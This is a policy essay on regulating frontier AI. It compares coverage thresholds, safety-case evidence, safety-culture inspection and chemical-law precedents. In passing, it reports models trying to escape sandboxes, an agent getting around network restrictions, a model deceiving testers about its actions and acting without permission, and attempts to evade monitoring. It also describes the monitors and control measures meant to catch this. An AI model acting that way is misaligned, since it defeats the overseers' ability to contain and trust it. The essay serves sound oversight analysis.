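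Training compute is also getting harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that failed halfway. If one model helps invent a more efficient design for the next, a regulator would have to decide whether to count any of the first model's compute toward the second. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

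Computation at the time of use, often called inference compute, is a more serious problem. A model can become more capable if it works on a question for longer or tries it many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective training compute (in powers of ten) = pretraining compute (in powers of ten) + 0.7 × increase in inference compute (in powers of ten)

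Each tenfold increase in inference compute is therefore worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The same model would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

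Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. Many methods stop helping after a certain point, and extra computation helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. This suggests that extra computation raises more concern about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, since a computer can't easily check whether a laboratory procedure would work. It is also expensive, so fewer people can afford it, but an attacker might need it for only one task.

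In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's proposals, and found that none imposes duties on computation at the time of use. Ansari also examined 20 ways to govern AI at that stage. Companies already sell or run the basic technology for 15 of them, but none would be adequate against a government that ran a model itself and wanted to evade the controls.

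Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also weakens the link between training compute and ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the small model keeps much of the larger one's skill, so the compute used in its own training is a poor guide to what it can do. A regulator could count the larger model's compute as well, but a company that trained its model on a competitor's public answers would not know that figure.

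Other companies can modify a model whose weights are open. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that does so generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10^25. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company that doesn't know the original figure can use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that threshold.

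Developers might also spread one training run across many small clusters, each too small to be monitored. *The Closing Window* considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create. Lower memory limits would require more intrusive inspections, and skilled developers might disguise the traffic.

Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the largest laboratories before training begins, since those laboratories use enormous amounts of compute. Compute is a much poorer guide to whether a smaller model is harmless.

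### Tested capability

A regulator could instead cover models that have shown a dangerous ability in tests. Deepika Raman and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds of this kind in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to a malicious user than sources such as scientific papers and the internet. Other thresholds include the ability to self-copy without help and the ability to persistently deceive evaluators about what the model can do.

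If a company sets its danger threshold at the level of a human expert, the Berkeley researchers suggest leaving a safety margin by stopping about halfway to that level, especially if the company plans to publish the model's weights. They also warn against comparing each new model only with models already available, because if each model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow without any single release looking unreasonable.

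Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability thresholds give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They also point out that a model may develop such an ability halfway through training, when it is hardest to measure.

Requiring developers to show that a model is not dangerous removes much of the incentive to test poorly. A developer that has not tested its model properly cannot rule out danger, so it must treat the model as dangerous. Several companies, including Anthropic, applied extra safeguards in 2025 for a similar reason.

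OpenAI applied the rule to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer, in July 2025. The company defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High anyway and released it with the safeguards for that level.

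On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model with the strongest cyber abilities restricted.

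In both cases, OpenAI classified the model as dangerous because of doubt, but released it without waiting for an outsider to accept evidence that it was safe. The company itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Affirmative safety would require a regulator to judge them too.

The rule also needs a standard of proof. The Berkeley researchers describe two ways to read a trial that measures how much a model helps people. A developer could compare either its best estimate or the upper end of the range of plausible values with the threshold.

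Suppose the threshold is an increase of 20 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a dangerous task. A trial finds an increase of 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 22. The estimate is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it, so the developer has not ruled out an increase of 20 points or more. With four times as many participants, the interval would be about half as wide. If the estimate stayed at 12, the interval would run from about 7 to 17, and the developer would have met the standard.

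Using the upper end of the estimated range gives developers a reason to run larger trials. If the rule uses the best estimate instead, a small, inconclusive trial will clear a model about half the time when the true effect is right at the threshold. But using the upper end also covers more harmless models. As models improve and pass most quick tests, "cannot rule out" may describe every leading model, and the rule would no longer distinguish between them.

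### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They would accept other figures, or a trigger based only on compute spending. They compare regulating companies to financial regulation, where regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product risky.

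A rule based on a developer's spending covers dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might own a skilled agent that knows no biology and a weaker model that knows a lot, which together are more dangerous than either alone. The Hugging Face breach is a good example of danger from how a company runs its models, and such a rule would have covered OpenAI even though the main model was an unreleased prototype.

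A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and only a few companies could plausibly be involved.

They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, and suggest large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since a small company's model could help a terrorist as much as a large one's.

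If affirmative safety rules apply to companies, somebody must still decide which products need proof of safety, because a covered company may release dozens a year, most of them harmless. For disclosure, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports, plus a report before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a significant risk of severe harm. A regulator could require a safety case for the same decisions, but it would rely on the company to recognise them.

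### Field of use and autonomy

Rules based on use cover AI in fields where mistakes matter, such as hiring, lending and medicine. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks it is feasible for governments to regulate applications of AI at home, but much harder to regulate the development of frontier systems around the world. A system is also easier to test when its use is known, as with medical devices.

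Use-based rules can apply to many companies. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's software decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses as users of AI, but the cost would still have fallen on many companies that did not build the system and could not explain how it worked. A use-based rule also would not help with a model that learned during training to deceive people, because its users could not detect the problem.

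A threshold based on autonomy would cover systems that can act for long periods without a person's approval. This would address concerns about long-horizon agents, which Cohen and colleagues would ban outright. No major law uses autonomy as its main criterion, but the European Commission can consider it when deciding whether to classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya lists the other criteria, which include test results, the tools a model can use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

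Autonomy is hard to measure because it depends on the software around a model and the permissions its user grants. A customer can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon by connecting it to email and a web browser. If a law covered any system that could act for eight hours without approval, a developer could avoid it by asking the user to click a button every seven hours. Such a law could also cover harmless machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners that run for hours without supervision.

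### Four developers under each rule

Suppose that the aim is to cover only systems that could contribute to a catastrophe, and consider four invented developers:

- A frontier laboratory trains a general-purpose agent with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $4 billion a year on research. It can't rule out that the agent would help someone build a biological weapon.
- A start-up takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 2 × 10^23 to train it on virus research, and removes its safeguards so that drug researchers get full answers. It spends $15 million a year. The product only answers questions, but it would give a terrorist substantial help. Nobody has tested for this.
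- A hospital builds a small triage tool that reorders the emergency queue by itself. An error could kill a patient but could not cause a catastrophe.
- A company publishes an open model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and spends $150 million a year. It used inefficient methods, and the model is far behind the frontier. Testers who tried to make it dangerous by retraining it failed.

The rule should therefore cover the laboratory and the start-up and leave out the other two.

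| Rule | Frontier laboratory | Start-up | Hospital | Open-model company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Wrongly missed | Left out | Wrongly covered |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Wrongly missed | Left out | Left out |
| Dangerous ability in tests | Covered, if doubt counts as danger | Covered only if somebody tests it | Left out | Left out |
| More than $1 billion a year | Covered | Wrongly missed | Left out | Left out |
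| Use in health care decisions | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly covered | Left out |
| Acts without approval | Covered | Wrongly missed | Wrongly covered | Left out |

A third of the original compute would be about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the start-up's extra training is far below that. Even if the regulator added both runs together, the total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP would still be below the EU's threshold. The start-up would probably also have too few customers for the European Commission to notice it.

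Whether the law should cover the hospital's tool depends on the law's purpose. Accountable Tech and its partners, whose Zero Trust framework covers tools for medicine and hiring, would say the use-based rule is right to include it. Existing rules on medical devices may already require evidence for such a tool.

The two-step approach would mistakenly cover the open-model company at first, but the company could end its coverage by running a round of tests and showing the results. The start-up would never reach the second step, because nobody would ask it for results. The "cannot rule out" rule can therefore correct a first step that covers too many developers, but not one that covers too few.

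There is a good case for setting the first threshold low and keeping the tests at that stage cheap. The Berkeley researchers call a threshold of 10^24 FLOP the most cautious of three options, but warn that it may create unnecessary burdens. If it covered 200 more developers and quick tests cost each of them $200,000, the total would be $40 million, less than many companies spend on training one large model. Most weak models would score poorly on quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so their developers could proceed without writing a safety case.

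A threshold of 10^24 would also cover the company that made the start-up's original model. The Berkeley researchers want testers to try the improvements that outsiders could reasonably be expected to make, especially before a company publishes a model's weights. If testers had retrained the original model on virus research, they might have found the danger before its maker released the weights.

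## What a developer would have to show about its models and its organisation

Wasil and colleagues divide the evidence a developer of a covered model would need into technical evidence, about the model, and operational evidence, about the company that builds and runs it. They concentrated on technical evidence, but the events of 2026 have made operational evidence look at least as important.

### Technical evidence

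Wasil and colleagues divide technical evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does when testers give it tasks or try to provoke it, and it is stronger when the tests are numerous, varied and close to real use. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice might train a model to answer medical questions, and an expert then checks whether it has learned to answer honestly or to give false answers that a novice would believe. The novice stands in for people supervising a model that knows more than they do.

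Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. A regulator could ask developers to predict how their system will behave in new situations, then compare the predictions with what it does. In a harder test, the developer gets two models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, but one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. The developer has to pick out that model from its internal workings alone. The test needs repeating because a guess would be right half the time, whereas guessing correctly on ten pairs in a row would happen only once in 1,024 attempts.

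Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the model. Wasil and colleagues mainly have in mind designs with mathematical guarantees, such as a proof that a piece of code meets its specification. They expect such designs to take more time or money, so governments might have to require them above a certain level of capability.

All three kinds of evidence have changed since 2024. Behavioural tests are harder to interpret because models recognise them more often, and the tests now sometimes reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A developer with that result can't argue that its model always behaves, so it has to show that its barriers stop the escape attempts. If a regulator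 allowed one escape in 10,000 runs, the barriers could fail in no more than one attempt in 150.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about the inner workings of neural networks that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. OpenAI says it now uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and sends suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This is decent evidence that the company would notice some kinds of misconduct by its models, but it falls well short of predicting what a model will do. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), so evidence about one model may not apply to its successor.

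Companies have turned to records of how they trained a model as developmental evidence. OpenAI, for example, now wants its teams to review training data and fix tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. These records can show whether training rewarded bad behaviour, though they can't guarantee that the model will behave well.

### Eight illustrative limits

The full list of example limits from Wasil and colleagues is below. They do not mean it as a ranking of priorities.

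| Example limit | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons made with AI; major cyberattacks; other serious threats to national security; widespread loss of control |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions; a widespread, significant increase in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | A sudden economic shock; an unprecedented concentration of power |

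Wasil and colleagues do not say what period these probabilities cover or discuss how they add up. A developer exactly at all eight limits could have up to about a one in 450 chance of causing at least one of the harms, mostly because of the two loosest limits. The limits also apply to each developer separately. If 20 developers each had a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack, the combined chance would be about one in 5,000.

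The electrical engineering standard that Wasil and colleagues cite classes a failure as "occasional" if its yearly chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and as "incredible" only if the chance is below one in ten million. If the limit for biological weapons is annual, it is at the rarer end of "occasional".

### Why test results depend on the company

A regulator who receives a good test result is relying on the company to have run the test properly, reported what it found and acted on any warning. The earlier calculation about agents that might fake good behaviour can take this reliance into account. In that calculation, passing a test that a dangerous model passes one time in 20 lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

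If the company also has a one in ten chance of missing or burying a bad result, a dangerous model appears to pass 14.5 per cent of the time, and a reported pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 3.5 per cent. If the company improved the test so that it missed only one dangerous model in 100, but kept handling results as badly, the chance of danger after a reported pass would still be about 2.7 per cent. Fixing how the company handles results would reduce that chance more than making the test five times better.

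OpenAI handled warning signs both badly and well in 2026. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff saw warning signs but did not connect them. But in September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Mowshowitz).

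The cancellation is good evidence that bad results can reach the people who decide on releases at OpenAI, and that those people sometimes act on them. It is weaker evidence of what the company does when a model is popular and profitable but its test results are worrying, which a regulator would also want to know. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users, so cancelling it served both safety and commercial interest.

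### What a regulator would examine inside a company

Wasil and colleagues concentrate on three operational factors: information security, emergency response and safety culture. For information security, a developer would have to show that thieves could not easily copy a model's weights. Wasil and colleagues cite Anthropic's original policy, which required security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. They say government officials would ideally check such claims. Since the 2026 incidents, a company must also keep its own agents from getting out.

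A developer would have to show that it can detect a sudden danger, tell its leaders and the government, and stop the system. A regulator could check this fairly directly by staging an emergency without warning and timing the response.

A developer would also have to show who has the right to stop a project and how the company reports incidents. In 2025 the leading companies gave the authority to stop a project to different bodies, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's internal councils reviewed plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reported to company leaders and a board committee.

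An advisory group can be ignored, so it matters whether anyone has a veto. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* recommends requiring several groups to each approve a risky step, arguing that engineers with a veto could have stopped that launch. It adds that such rules are easy to ignore if leaders don't take them seriously.

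A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a regulator that treated a low count as a sign of safety would reward companies for monitoring less. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get around safeguards and evade monitoring. Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would raise the count, but it would also show how often the safeguards are needed.

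A regulator would also need to settle in advance whether reporting duties apply to systems that are never meant for release, such as the research prototype behind the July breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers models in internal use only where the risk comes from getting around oversight.

### How inspectors assess safety culture in nuclear plants

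The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regards a safety culture as strong when people and organisations treat safety as an overriding priority. Its Operational Safety Review Teams of international experts visit nuclear plants to assess this. They read documents, interview and survey employees, examine the organisation's past decisions, and watch staff carry out procedures. They check, for instance, whether leaders spend enough on safety, employees understand the risks, and staff report problems.

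These methods work best together. A plant manager may tell the team that any operator can stop work over a safety concern. The team can then ask operators whether they believe this, look for a record of someone stopping work, and find out what happened to that person afterwards.

Some evidence links safety culture survey results to actual safety. In a 2014 study, Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared survey answers from staff at nearly all American nuclear plants with the plants' performance. Plants with better survey results tended to have better safety records at the time, but the evidence that surveys predict later performance was weaker.

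Regulators have also badly misjudged a plant. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later reported that the NRC had inspected the plant less closely because it regarded the owner as a good performer. The NRC had no adequate way to assess safety culture at the time, and it added safety culture to its oversight in 2006.

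Wasil and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to score well on an independent assessment of its safety culture. Davis-Besse is a reason for regulators not to relax their scrutiny after a good score. A bad score is more useful, because regulators can use it to decide where to look harder. AI companies also have no long record of accidents and near misses to check the scores against, so for some years nobody would know how well the scores predicted accidents.

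Former employees can tell a regulator things that current employees may not. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken". He described constant sprints and a reliance on trial and error. He wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

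Robinson is only one witness, though a well-placed one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four other people who had recently left senior posts in ethics or safety at OpenAI by August, including the head of safety systems. The departures alone can't establish why these people left, but an assessor with the power to interview them in confidence could find out.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

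On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that teams would write before they start or continue frontier training runs. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for training as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

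In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing describes a procedure in which the training team writes a case explaining how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run.

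The executives in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and incident response, and this counts in their performance appraisals. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that the company should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for instance if that model graded or produced training data for another model.

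Inside OpenAI, these guidelines move the default towards affirmative safety, because someone must make the case for a run and several people must approve it before it goes ahead. But the approvers are all executives of the company that wants the model, and nobody outside can overrule them. OpenAI has also not said how strong the case must be.

The rule on appraisals gives executives a personal reason to take safety seriously, but if incidents hurt their appraisals, they may also prefer that their teams record fewer incidents. OpenAI could reduce this danger by rewarding people who report problems early. The dissent is easier to defend, because it makes at least one person responsible for finding faults, although that person still works for the same managers.

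Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but he does not think they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the veto power.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now manages risk from training to release. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training models to behave well, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring. During research, frontier models train without access to the live internet. Once employees use a model internally, they can give it access to the web, company messages and code. Isolation then protects the company less, so the model's behaviour and monitoring matter more.

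According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. It has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. The company accepts that requiring safety cases will slow its releases.

Most of the delay in an emergency would come before the stop order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent page and are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour, though the response in July was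 far slower. In doubtful cases the activity now stops, as advocates of affirmative safety want.

### Scores for companies' published frameworks

A company's own account of its procedures is hard to judge without a comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations from the framework and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

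Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
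| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. AI companies could copy much of this from other industries, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Analysing the risks of a new model may need methods that don't exist yet, which perhaps explains why even the best practices in that area add up to only 39 per cent.

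The weakest areas include some that affirmative safety depends on. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

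Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so their scores are better evidence of what companies have promised than of how safe they are. A careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what is written and that scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, also helped write *Affirmative safety* and the benchmark behind the criteria, so the scores partly measure how far companies agree with him. The scores also predate the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

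The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas of company practice. Its highest grade in July 2025 was a C+, also for Anthropic. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a stake in the result. Still, the two groups used different methods and both ranked Anthropic first, and neither was impressed by any of the companies.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

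In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models could secretly work against the company. The team will examine four claims:

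- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims draw on all three kinds of technical evidence that Wasil and colleagues describe, and the claim about internal use also depends on the company's records. Apollo will see training checkpoints, data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. It will publish two reports, which will also cover what it could not assess.

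OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

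Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs, which is narrower than an employee's access. The limit on using conversations would matter even more in an assessment of safety culture, which relies heavily on interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored her warning, and no document recorded it, the public would learn of it only if OpenAI agreed.

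The evaluators also cannot stop a model. Their reports could make it much harder for OpenAI to overstate the model's safety, and could give a regulator evidence to act on, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed.

### Staged culture and paper safety

Companies can prepare for inspections by coaching staff for interviews and writing policies nobody follows, and their safety cases can become paperwork that does little to make their systems safer.

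Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash is the best-known account of this. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The likely cause was fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the case wrongly treated the one that proved fatal as improbable. QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, was supposed to check the work and did not do so properly.

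Paperwork can also make people think less about danger in their everyday work. Aerossurance's *Culpable Culture of Compliance?* (2016) discusses an Australian investigation into the death of a ship's bosun, who fell into the sea after going down an outside ladder to fish during his lunch break. The investigators considered whether emphasising compliance without thinking about risk can make people less safe.

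Supporters of affirmative safety can answer that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the duty to show safety. The "risk cases" he proposed would have been shorter and easier to understand than existing safety cases, and they would have been used to look for faults, much as OpenAI's written dissent is. Nimrod also shows that a second signature adds little if the second reader doesn't review the case properly, so a regulator should ask what a reviewer changed or rejected.

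Some evidence is much harder to stage than documents or rehearsed answers about a commitment to safety. A company can't easily fake its response to an unannounced drill or an attempted break-in by hired testers, or a costly launch delay. Assessors can question former employees as well as current ones, and can compare what managers promised with what they later did.

A company can still deceive inspectors, because it has more money and expertise than they do and staff who fear for their jobs may say little. Operational evidence is more reliable for showing that a company is badly run than for showing that it is well run, so a regulator can more safely use it to reject a weak case than to excuse gaps in the technical evidence.

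## What chemical regulation shows about who should prove safety

Governments have asked chemical companies for evidence about their products for decades, but they have differed on who bears the burden of proof. For forty years, American law mostly required officials to prove that a chemical was dangerous. In 2007, the European Union shifted much of the burden to companies. The two systems cover many of the same substances, often made by the same firms. But their budgets and courts also differ, so comparing them can suggest the effect of the burden of proof but can't isolate it.

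### The American law of 1976

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals such as solvents, dyes and flame retardants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it.

The Act treated existing chemicals differently from new ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without providing new evidence. To restrict one, EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk".

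A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making it. It had to describe the chemical and its intended uses and submit any test results it had, but it did not have to run any tests. EPA could extend the review to 180 days or restrict the chemical if it found cause for concern. If EPA did nothing, the company could start production when the period ended, even though nobody had judged the chemical to be safe.

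EPA could require a company to test a chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a great deal of it and many people or much of the environment were exposed to it. It also had to write a formal rule, which could take years. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that might provide it. The same circular problem makes it hard to decide which AI models to cover.

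In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of 62,000 chemicals. Only about 15 per cent of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test results. Companies had to tell EPA if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report. Rothschild (2024) writes that companies have never safety-tested the vast majority of chemicals in use.

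### The asbestos ban

Asbestos, a mineral fibre that resists fire, causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. EPA started work on restricting it in 1979. After a panel reviewed more than 100 studies, the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a rule to end almost all uses in three stages. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in later years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

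Companies challenged the rule, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, sent it back to EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court relied on the Act's instruction to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. A ban was the heaviest measure on the Act's list, so EPA had to show that lighter ones, such as warning labels or limits on use, would not be enough. EPA had only compared a ban with having no new rules. The judges wanted it to start with the lightest measure and work upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each.

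The judges also thought that parts of the ban cost far too much for the lives they would save, by EPA's own figures:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

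The rule as a whole looks much cheaper, at about $3 million to $5.4 million for each of the 148 lives it was expected to save, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit. The court said that on those figures it would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes. It refused because EPA had not studied whether replacement brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths, even though an engineering report it had commissioned raised that possibility. EPA had also declined to assess the cancer risk from substitutes such as PVC pipe.

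EPA made its own case look weaker by counting only the lives saved by 2000. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and a 20-year-old who started work at the time of the ruling would have been at risk for more than 30 years after 2000. The agency then relied on the later lives it had not counted to justify the cost, and the court would not allow this.

The court was right to ask whether the ban would make brakes less safe, since it might then have killed more people than it saved. The demand to rule out every lighter measure was harder for EPA to meet. The standard of proof was fairly lenient on paper, because "substantial evidence" can be less than the weight of the evidence, but EPA still had to prove that nothing milder would work. AI developers could face a similar difficulty under affirmative safety if the law required them to prove that their systems have no dangerous abilities.

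The court later confirmed that EPA could ban products that companies had already stopped making, but most of the rule was gone. Within a week of the decision, environmentalists were calling it proof that the Act was inadequate, according to a press report cited by Nakayama (1992). Rothschild reports that people long considered the Act a dead letter after that. EPA had failed with one of the best-studied carcinogens, so it had little reason to try again with a less-studied chemical.

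Asbestos is weaker evidence for moving the burden of proof to companies than it first appears. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban the remaining uses of asbestos by 2005, under older rules that put the burden on officials, as American rules did. But European officials did not have to meet the American test.

### The 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act with support from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The agency considers cost only later, when it chooses restrictions. EPA can now order tests without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous.

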